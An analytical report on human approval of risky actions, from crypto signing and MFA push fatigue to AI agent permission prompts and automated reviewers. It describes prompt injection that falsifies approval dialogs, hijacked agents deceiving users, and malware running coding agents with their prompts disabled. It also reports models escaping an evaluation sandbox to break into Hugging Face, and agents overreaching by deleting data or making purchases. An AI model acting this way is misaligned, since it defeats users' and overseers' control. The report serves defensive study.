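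The experiment can't separate the effect of the plain language from that of the risk labels. Participants mentioned the labels more often than anything else, and a red label next to the button nearly gives people the answer. ERC-7730 standardises the description but not a risk rating, so clear signing without risk labels may help less. Participants had no money at stake, and a third of the requests were high-risk, far more than most owners would expect to see. The published percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people better than two groups of 64, and some statistical tests refer to 103 participants, so the results may leave out about a fifth of the sample.

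One participant worried that a wrong explanation "would be worse than no explanation". Clear signing has this problem because an owner who can't read the raw data has to trust whoever wrote the description, the reviewers who vouched for it and the wallet maker who accepted it. A false description that passed their checks could be more persuasive than a string of code.

An accurate description can include the recipient's address, but it can't show that the recipient is honest. It may also go out of date, because some contracts, like Bybit's wallet, can switch to new code while keeping the same address.

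Whether clear signing would have helped Bybit's signers catch the attack depends partly on what they were used to seeing. The attackers' contract was new, so it should have had no trusted description, and the devices would have shown raw data instead. That would have been a strong warning if the signers normally saw readable text, but hardly evidence of danger if most harmless requests were also unreadable. Clear signing should therefore become more useful as more contracts have descriptions, even for transactions that still lack one.

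The attackers had also given their function the same name and inputs as the standard function for sending tokens. A wallet that based its description on the name could have displayed a reassuring "transfer". A safe wallet has to match the description to the specific contract as well as the function. The signers would also have had to look at their devices, and an informative display makes that more likely but not certain.

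### Wallets and agents compared

An agent's approval prompt resembles a wallet's signing request, but differs from it in ways that affect which remedies will work.

| | Hardware wallet | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The application prepares the transaction; with clear signing, a separate author supplies the labels | The agent writes the command, and often a description of it |
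| On whose screen it appears | The device's own screen, usually after a web page has shown its version | Usually the computer or app on which the user is working with the agent |
| How often people are asked | Often once or twice per task, for example for an allowance and then a trade | Sometimes more than 50 times in a session |
| Whether the action can be undone | Almost never | It depends: users can often restore an edited file, but not recall an email |
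| Who can check it | The owner, any co-signers and outside reviewers of a public contract | Usually the user alone, sometimes with an automated reviewer |

Wallets have an advantage in the second row because a hardware wallet has a separate screen that malicious software on the computer shouldn't be able to alter, although Bybit's signers didn't use it. People using AI agents seldom have such a screen, so if an attacker controls the program that displays the prompts, they usually have no other way to see the real action.

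Descriptions are also easier to produce for wallets than for AI agents. Thousands of people call the same function of the same contract, so one carefully reviewed description can serve them all. A similar approach could work for an agent's fixed tools, such as one that sends a payment to a named recipient. It wouldn't work well for a script the agent has just written, because nobody has had time to review it and perhaps nobody else will ever run it.

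The biggest difference is how often people have to decide. Most blockchain transactions carry a fee, and owners typically sign only when they want to move or trade something. Some click through requests out of habit, according to Qin and Duan, but unreadable displays seem to cause much of the trouble. In their experiment, a better display cut approvals of the unlimited allowance by almost three quarters.

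Agent users face unreadable requests too, and clearer prompts reduced unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues. But users also have to keep reading a long series of mostly harmless prompts, and plain language doesn't help once they stop reading.

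## How attackers obtain approvals

An attacker can pressure a person directly for approval, or hijack an agent the person already trusts and have the agent request it. Criminals have used direct pressure for years, and incident reports give some idea of how often it works. Evidence on whether people approve a hijacked agent's requests still comes from experiments and demonstrations.

### Repeated login requests

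Many companies protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Often, when someone enters the right password, an app on the account owner's phone asks the owner to approve the login with a tap. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this request repeatedly until the owner approves it.

In September 2022, an attacker broke into Uber through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought the contractor's company password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed it. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor didn't approve the first requests but eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts, reached a tool that finance staff use to manage invoices,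 posted a message to the whole company and apparently downloaded some internal messages. Uber was still investigating when it published this account, but had seen no sign that the attacker reached customers' accounts, payment details or trip histories.

The contractor's earlier refusals didn't protect Uber for long, because the attacker needed only one acceptance. Weinert's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accepted a simple login request on the first try. If every request independently had that 1% chance, five requests would succeed against 4.9% of people and 50 requests against about 39%. Real answers aren't independent, because some people would never accept and others become more likely to accept as they get annoyed. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity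 agency, CISA, describes attackers sending hundreds of requests in a short time until the user accepts by accident or out of fatigue.

Most successful attacks don't seem to need many requests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analysed 15,000 attacks of this kind from June 2023 to May 2024. Users accepted a request in 5% of them. Most of those users had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 or more. In the United States, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 in the morning, when many people are logging in to start work and could easily mistake the attacker's request for their own.

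Although security specialists call these "MFA fatigue attacks", confusion may explain more of the acceptances than fatigue does. The data aren't sufficient to confirm this, because attackers seem to have sent most people only a few requests. Long runs of requests would therefore account for few of the acceptances even if they worked better.

Attacks that succeed only 5% of the time can still do a lot of damage. In the first quarter of 2024, users accepting fraudulent requests were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Cisco Talos responded to. That share can be much higher than the success rate because attackers try many people, and incident responders mostly see the attempts that worked. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) reports that Microsoft counted about 6,000 attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023. If 1% of those succeeded,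 attackers were getting into about 60 accounts a day.

People did far better with these login requests than Anthropic's testers did with planted commands. One reason is that login requests are easier to judge, because people usually know whether they have just tried to log in and don't need technical knowledge to answer. They can also refuse by doing nothing. The requests in Cisco's data expired after 60 seconds, and "no response" was the most common reason attacks failed. But ignoring an agent's request holds up work the user wants done. The agent's request also arrives during a task the user started, so it doesn't look out of place.

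### Number matching

Number matching requires the user to type a two-digit number from the login screen into the app on their phone, instead of just tapping to approve. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, and a random guess would be right about one time in a hundred. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from the Western Australian government, points out that every request has a new number, so an attacker gains little by sending more requests.

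Weinert wrote that number matching "eliminated" these attacks in live customer environments when combined with details about the login's app and location. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*, almost 10,000 organisations were already using number matching daily, and Microsoft later made it standard in its Authenticator app. Weinert's claim is plausible, since nobody can type an unseen number by reflex. But he didn't say how many customers or attacks the studies covered. The studies also tested number matching and the login details together, so they can't show how much each one helped.

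Number matching doesn't help if the attacker can get the number to the user. Weinert acknowledged that an attacker could send it through another channel, though users shouldn't accept it. For example, a caller claiming to be from the IT department might persuade someone to type it in.

Number matching doesn't stop a fake login page that relays everything between the user and the real service. The user started the login, so they expect an approval request, and the fake page can show them the real number. Cisco Talos' *State of the art phishing MFA bypass* explains that these pages capture the authentication cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. The attacker can then use the account without another approval. Cisco Talos recommends WebAuthn, a login standard that replaces the password with a cryptographic key, but few organisations have adopted it. Other attackers avoid the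 login request by stealing a cookie from a session that is already open, or by persuading IT staff to register the attacker's phone.

A hijacked agent would get past number matching too. Typing the right number shows that the user can see the session that made the request. But the agent makes its request inside the user's own session, so the user would see the right number and type it in.

### Real permission screens

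In consent phishing, the victim approves an attacker's application on a real permission screen. The application may be named like a harmless tool, such as a document viewer. The victim follows a link and logs in to their usual email or storage provider, which then asks whether the application may read their mail or files. People who have learned to check a website's address for signs of phishing will find nothing wrong, because the address is genuine.

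MFA doesn't help, since the victim logs in themselves and completes every check. The consent screen may describe the permissions accurately, but it can't show who is really behind the application or what they will do with the data. The application can keep its access after the victim has forgotten about it, and changing the password doesn't necessarily remove that access. As with an unlimited token allowance, the victim has to find the permission and withdraw it.

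Device code phishing is similar. Televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard often show a short code, which the owner enters on a login page on their phone or computer. In the attack, the attacker starts a login and gives the victim its code through a message or web page. The victim enters the code on the provider's real page and unknowingly logs the attacker in. In one campaign that Microsoft described, a "Continue to Microsoft" button started the process. Microsoft listed device code phishing among attackers' new methods in its 2025 annual security report. The attack works because someone can type the right code without knowing which login it belongs to. Number matching fails for the same reason when an attacker passes on the number.

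### Commands that people run themselves

ClickFix is a trick in which a web page persuades visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers. The page usually shows a routine check that the visitor is human, a browser update or an error message with a supposed fix. It presents the command as the last step.

Help Net Security's *Fake Zillow pages use ClickFix NetSupport RAT to target apartment hunters* (2026) describes pages that imitated apartment reviews on Zillow, an American property website. Visitors thought they were passing a check to read the reviews. Those who complied installed remote-control software that hid its window and gave the attacker access to any file they could open themselves. EfficientIP, the company that traced the pages, didn't see how victims reached them. Its security chief, Karim Hossen, thinks scammers probably sent the links directly to renters, perhaps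 while posing as landlords.

Fake checks that ask visitors to run a command work partly because people have completed countless harmless checks, and one more doesn't seem unusual. Böhme and Köpsell suggested a similar effect for consent dialogs that look like licence agreements. Few visitors can tell what the command will do, and they want what is behind the check. According to SecurityBrief UK, the method also gets past conventional file scanning because users enter the commands into trusted system tools.

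Mishcon de Reya's *Picture This* (2026), a law firm's note on the technique, points out that ClickFix relies on persuasion rather than a fixed technical flaw, so attackers can change the story or the command once defenders recognise it. Users can identify the fake checks by one simple rule, which is that a genuine check never requires them to run a command. No equally simple rule exists for a coding agent's prompts, because running commands is part of the agent's job.

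ClickFix is common, but estimates vary with whose incidents are counted. It accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team investigated how an attacker first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports a share of 14.9% in a different set of incidents from March to May 2026. ReliaQuest's *Threat spotlight what's trending top cyber attacker techniques* reports that ClickFix caused more malware incidents than any other method from December 2025 to February 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike found that incidents with fake human-verification checks rose by 563% during 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya.

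Some of the losses are small. SC Media's *Cisco Talos warns of ClickFix attacks using trusted services* describes a campaign against cryptocurrency traders in which investigators traced at least $10,000 in Bitcoin. Others could be much larger. DeGrazia's *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* reports that criminals linked to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, are also turning to ClickFix.

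The broader figures on phishing are harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* reports that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the incidents in Microsoft's 2026 report, up from 7% a year earlier, while other social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. The combined share rose from 22% to 30%. But Microsoft's 2025 report had put the combined share at 28%, so the increase may be much smaller than that. Phishing began just over half of the incidents Cisco Talos handled between March and June 2026, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*.

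These phishing figures don't measure how often attackers obtain an approval, because they include people who only typed a password into a fake page. The ClickFix figures don't show what share of the people who saw the page fell for it, because nobody counted those who closed it.

### When the agent deceives its user

All of these attacks require the victim to accept a message, page or request from a stranger. A hijacked agent has an advantage because the user chose it, gave it a task and is waiting for the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice that an agent is acting against them in *Are You Sure?*.

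The experiment, published in February, had 303 participants, most of them well educated and regular users of AI. Each worked through three of nine tasks with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had planted an attack in every task.

| What the user wanted | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Cover letters for job applications | Added an odd spelling |
| The best candidate from a set of CVs | Favoured one candidate because of hidden text in the CV |
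| A medical report from a depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed |
| An assessment of a job candidate's code | Misjudged the code's quality and security |
| An answer with sources from the web | Stopped searching and made up the citations |
| Help adding a software library | Recommended a malicious package |
| A health appointment and a flight | Put private medical details in the flight booking |
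| Replies to emails | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| The best way to make a trip | Inflated one company's price to favour another |

Before starting, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive problems with AI. Yet with a standard disclaimer at the beginning, only 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and only 2.7% correctly described the attack. Confidence made no difference, as 8.04% of the more confident participants noticed something, compared with 8.89% of the less confident.

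The 8.6% and 2.7% are probably shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of participants. Elsewhere, they count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. The two results are consistent if people who noticed one attack usually missed the others. On that reading, more participants became suspicious at some point than the headline figure suggests, but most were still deceived every time.

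The 2.7% is also based on a stricter standard than people need to meet to protect themselves. A traveller who notices that a price looks wrong and checks it elsewhere is safe, even without knowing how the attacker changed it. But someone may also notice an oddity and carry on anyway. The experiment measured what people noticed, not whether they approved a harmful action, so neither percentage shows how often people would catch an attack at an approval prompt. Because every task contained an attack, the results also don't show how often people would have reported something odd when there was no attack.

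### Who noticed

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other people. With the standard disclaimer, the professionals noticed attacks 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and don't question how it produced that work.

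That could be true, but the gap between 6.8% and 9.6% is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also gave the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the two groups didn't face the same mix of attacks. The results are better evidence that expertise doesn't protect people than that it makes them worse. The gap was larger for education. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.64% of the time, compared with 10.68% for those with less education.

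The strongest associations were with what people thought of the agent's work:

| Participants' view or experience | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| Output didn't match expectations | 24.29% |
| Output matched expectations | 6.91% |
| Low trust in the agent during the task | 23.19% |
| Higher trust during the task | 7.02% |
| Had seen AI go wrong before, or weren't sure | 9.52% |
| Had never seen AI go wrong | 5.04% |

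Li and colleagues conclude that a sceptical "security mindset" protects people, but participants rated the agent's output and their trust in it after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything. Someone who has just spotted an invented citation will naturally report low trust. Noticing the attack may therefore have caused the distrust, rather than distrust helping people notice the attack.

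Trust measured before the experiment is a better test of the idea, but the paper's analyses of it conflict. One found that people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust than those who didn't (3.68 versus 3.96 out of 5). Another found no link between initial trust and noticing. Earlier bad experiences with AI, which can't have been a result of the experiment, seemed to help people notice attacks slightly more often.

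The researchers also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the example questionnaire asks about severity only after explaining the attack, so participants may not have seen the risk while they were working.

### What the warnings changed

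Participants saw one of three warnings. The first was the standard disclaimer, shown once at the start, which only 24% of people recalled seeing. The second was a small reminder next to every response from the agent, and with it people noticed attacks 20.0% of the time. The third was an alert that interrupted people when the agent produced something suspicious, and with it they noticed attacks 25.0% of the time.

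The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. The share who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for the cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the trip, where people had to compare prices elsewhere, and from 9.3% to 15% for the emails, where they had to work out what the agent had done in their mailbox. This fits the earlier calculation that a warning is worth little if reading it doesn't help the person find the danger.

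The comparison between warnings is less certain than it appears. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60, and the overall results fit the tables. If 60 people saw the alert, each task in that group had only about 20 participants, and each 15% figure represents three people.

A real system would also have to recognise suspicious output before interrupting anyone. If it interrupted people over harmless output too, they could become habituated to the alert, but the experiment was too short to show this effect.

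Participants who saw one of the stronger warnings but missed the attacks often trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them, and one said an alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". An approval prompt could reassure people in the same way, by leading them to assume that something has already checked the action.

### A software flaw or the user's responsibility?

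The attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment corrupted the agent's work, but attackers may also be able to corrupt the approval prompt itself. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx showed that an attacker can make an agent's approval prompt misleading by injecting text into what the agent reads, in demonstrations involving Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic acknowledged the reports in August 2025 but classified them as "informational". Microsoft acknowledged a report in October and later closed it without a fix, saying the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

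The article doesn't give either company's full reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for treating the problem as the user's responsibility. The agent has to read something the attacker wrote, and users have some control over what it reads. The action still needs approval from a user with the authority to run it, so the attacker hasn't broken through the permission system. Microsoft's guidance for VS Code already tells users to check a tool's actual inputs, so a user who approves without checking them has ignored the instructions.

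Checkmarx argues that the approval prompt is a security control meant to protect against prompt injection. If an injection can also change what the person sees, the control fails against the attack it is meant to stop. The Checkmarx researchers wrote that a compromised prompt makes the human safeguard "trivially easy to bypass". Users can't be expected to make up for this by reading more carefully if the prompt is their only source of information. Unlike Bybit's signers, they usually have no separate device to check.

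Responsibility should depend on whether the approval prompt still shows the real action. If it does, a careful user could refuse, so the user bears some responsibility, even though few people read that carefully. If the prompt hides the action or shows a different one, the user should not be held responsible, because even a careful user can't see what they are approving and only the developer can fix that.

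The researchers want developers to make prompts clearer, limit their length and clean up untrusted text before displaying it, and they want users to be more attentive and sceptical. They also say that no single fix would eliminate the problem, which may partly explain why the companies didn't treat it as an ordinary bug. But companies can still reduce the risk, and a reader of either classification might wrongly conclude that the prompts were reliable.

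### Real attacks and demonstrations

Attackers have used the repeated login requests, device code phishing and ClickFix pages against real victims. Li and colleagues' attacks were simulations, and Checkmarx's misleading prompts were demonstrations by researchers. No public report appears to trace a confirmed loss to a person who approved a hijacked agent's request.

Attackers have misused coding agents without needing anyone's approval. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) describes malware called s1ngularity, which spread through altered software packages in August 2025. It looked for coding agents, including Claude Code, on infected computers and ran them with their approval prompts switched off to search for passwords and other secrets. The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

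The lack of confirmed losses through approval is only weak evidence that the danger is small. Many users skip the prompts, and attackers who can trick people into running a command directly may not bother with an agent. Such losses would also be hard to recognise, because the system's records may show only that an authorised user approved the action, and that user may never learn that the request came from an attacker.

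## Asking less often: sandboxes, standing rules and automated review

Reading a prompt carefully is worthwhile only when it has a reasonable chance of being about something dangerous, and most prompts don't. A system can raise that chance by handling harmless requests itself. It can confine the agent to a sandbox, apply standing rules written by the user, or have a second model review each action. Each method reduces the number of prompts but also lets some dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them.

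### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox limits which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. In Codex, the operating system enforces the limits, so they still apply if the agent misreads its task or follows an attacker's instructions. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval only to go outside it.

OpenAI has published two figures from its own staff's use of Codex that give a rough idea of how many actions this settles. An automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the agent's requests to leave the sandbox, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, including those that stayed inside. If s is the share of actions that needed to leave, then

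s × (1 − 0.991) = 1 − 0.9993

which makes s about 0.078. So roughly 8% of actions needed a review, and the other 92% ran inside the sandbox without one. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 9%, and the calculation assumes that both figures describe the same traffic. The number of prompts saved is also smaller than 92%, since many of those actions only read files and wouldn't have triggered a prompt anyway.

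A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions within those limits. An agent confined to a project folder can still wipe out a day's unsaved changes there. Users can usually undo edits with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of the code, but only if they saved a copy first. Anthropic's auto mode now checks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

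Other tasks can't be isolated because their purpose is to change something outside the sandbox, such as sending an email, deploying software, paying an invoice or updating a shared database. Blocking the access an agent needs for these tasks would prevent mistakes, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the work. Anthropic also describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxes therefore remove many of the lowest-stakes prompts but leave most of the important ones.

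A sandbox's isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 logged actions over several days, according to Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in*. Ordinary coding is very different from a hacking test, but the incident is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone.

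### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules let users make decisions before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether people without software backgrounds can protect themselves this way. In August 2026, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

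Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- 44 people had help from an automated reviewer. A model had already allowed 8 of the actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the person.
- 35 people wrote their own rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

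| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut prompts by about 40%, but the small time saving could have been due to chance.

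The rules offered little protection because most of them left the decision to the people who had written them. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The 35 rule-writers faced a total of 245 cases of overreach. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Their "ask" rules prompted them about the other 199, and they approved 133.

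If they had approved only 40.3% of the 199, like the people who answered every prompt, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach and matched that group. So the whole gap comes from how they answered prompts. The gap can't be fully explained by the most cautious people choosing "never" and leaving the more willing ones to answer, because 60.4% of all overreach in this group went ahead even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are counted as refusals.

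The study can't show why rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have taken a prompt that followed their own rule as proof that the system was working. Some of them had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, yet when they later received prompts for such actions, they approved 24 of 56.

Assignment to the groups wasn't entirely random, because the researcher found that the rule-writing group was smaller than the others and later recruited more people for that group alone. These late recruits make up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was 25.0 points, so they didn't create the result. The study had no institutional or employer funding.

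The 66.8% is not an unsafe approval rate, because nothing real was at stake and some of the overreach was fairly harmless. Even among people who were asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they liked the idea. The choices about private information are harder to explain, since every such request in the experiment was overreach and "never" would have had no downside. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, but they couldn't have known what the assistant would ask for.

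Rules about consequences also require a way to identify which tools spend money or delete things. The researcher built a model for this and tested it separately. When a simulated user set a category to "never", the model failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to the category and wrongly blocked 4% of those that didn't. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but caused more unnecessary prompts. The test didn't include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

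### Learning rules from past answers

A system could also infer a user's rules from their earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked roughly 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. The researchers' model then predicted each person's remaining answers from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences.

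The model correctly predicted 85.1% of the firm answers ("always share" or "never share"). It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. A system that always said yes would have scored about 69%, because that share of the firm answers were "always share". Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always saying yes. With one to four earlier answers, it scored 77.7%.

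The model was 94.4% accurate when it answered only if it was very confident, but it then answered only about a quarter of requests. It did worst on sensitive information. For payment details it was right 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that people would have granted. People would therefore still have to answer many of the most important questions, though the model's mistakes on those leaned towards caution.

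Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, so a model that learned to repeat their bad choices would count as accurate. People often chose badly. All but 3% of participants shared unnecessary data with the tool at least once, and when people wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

Copying past choices therefore copies careless ones too, and real approvals would probably make worse training data than the study's answers. Wu and colleagues asked people about their privacy concerns before they started and attached a warning to every question. People clicking through prompts at work don't get these reminders to be careful. A safer approach, suggested by the August experiment, is to propose a narrow rule after repeated approvals and ask the user to confirm it. For example, the system might offer to allow messages to one familiar recipient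 but keep asking about new ones, though the user still has to read the proposal.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Automated review hands the decision on each action to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action passes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that only read, and actions covered by a narrow standing rule, go ahead. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
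2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because users can review and reverse them.
3. A reviewing model judges everything else. A quick check comes first, and only actions that it flags get a slower one.

The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as permission. By default, the reviewer treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, including deleting data in bulk, switching off logs and changing shared resources.

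The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read, so an attacker's text in a web page can't influence the reviewer directly. However, if the agent uses a job number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

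OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement in Codex. The agent stays in its sandbox with the same limits as before, but a separate agent approves or denies its requests to act outside it. The main difference from auto mode is that Codex relies on the sandbox to decide whether routine actions can run, while auto mode decides many of them by type of action.

Both products interrupt people much less. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. This is plausible because approving 99.1% of requests would alone reduce stops by a factor of about 111, and Codex often finds another way after a refusal without involving the user. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

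### How much it misses

Most tests of auto mode come from Anthropic or from firms working with it.

| Test | Who ran it | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreach by agents, March 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Missed 17% of 52 actions |
| Ordinary actions by staff's agents, March 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to leak data, March 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% of 1,000 |
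| Invented attacks placed in real coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Not stated | Missed 7% after improvements |
| Prompt injection | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | No successes in 720 attempts on each of three models |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from agents that really did overreach. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a reviewing model might also find harder to spot.

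In the independent stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, auto mode's miss rate was well above 17%.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the improved reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the gains carried over to unfamiliar attacks, Anthropic probably hadn't just patched individual cases. But the attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

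Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injections, ten times each, against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode itself blocks attacks, because the models resisted almost all of them without it. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts. And if repeated attempts at the same attack tend to end the same way, the sample is closer to 72 attacks than 2,160, and the true success rate in auto mode could still be about 4%.

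The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. The sandbox, which full access removes, may account for some of that reduction. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor and acknowledges that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test did not cover the safeguards in either company's browser products.

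OpenAI measured Auto-review's usefulness on requests that its own staff had approved in March 2026. It tested safety largely on invented cases, since real traffic contains few dangerous ones. The 99.1% approval rate therefore measures how often Auto-review approved requests that staff had also approved. It can't show whether Auto-review or the staff were wrong about the other 0.9%.

### Harm in real sessions

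To find out whether auto mode reduces harm in practice, Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The users had all agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

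Unlike the 1,053 paid testers, these users had something to lose, so the comparison answers the most serious objection to that experiment. It's encouraging that auto mode also did better here. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind its systems flagged. Let f be the share of sessions flagged. The rate of serious harm among all sessions, as far as the flags catch it, is

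f × 6.3% with manual approval, and f × 2.4% with auto mode

If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two rates would be the same. That could happen if, for example, auto mode sessions ran longer and so had more chances to trigger a flag.

Users also chose their own mode. Someone who keeps manual approval because they work on live databases will see more serious accidents in either mode than someone writing a small website. The figures fit the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but they can't establish it without information about what the two groups were doing.

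### After the reviewer blocks an action

If blocked actions go to the user as prompts, the prompts that remain are much more worth reading. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 is dangerous. At the error rates from March, auto mode would block about 40 harmless requests in every 10,000 and 83% of the dangerous ones, so about one blocked request in 49 would be dangerous. With a loss of 40 hours, the time worth spending on each prompt would rise from the 7.2 seconds calculated earlier to 24 minutes.

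But people might not spend that time. In the August experiment, the reviewer referred all 7 cases of overreach and only 3 harmless actions to the person, so most of the prompts people saw were overreach. They still approved 46.1% of it. People who answered all 18 prompts approved 40.3%, so there is no sign that a higher share of overreach made people more careful. However, 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, and a longer experiment might have favoured the group with fewer prompts.

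When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. The user hears about the block only if the agent asks for permission or is blocked repeatedly. If nobody is available to answer, repeated blocks end the run. Most wrongful blocks cause little disruption because the agent only has to try once more.

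Blocks alone are weak evidence that auto mode is stopping dangerous actions. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

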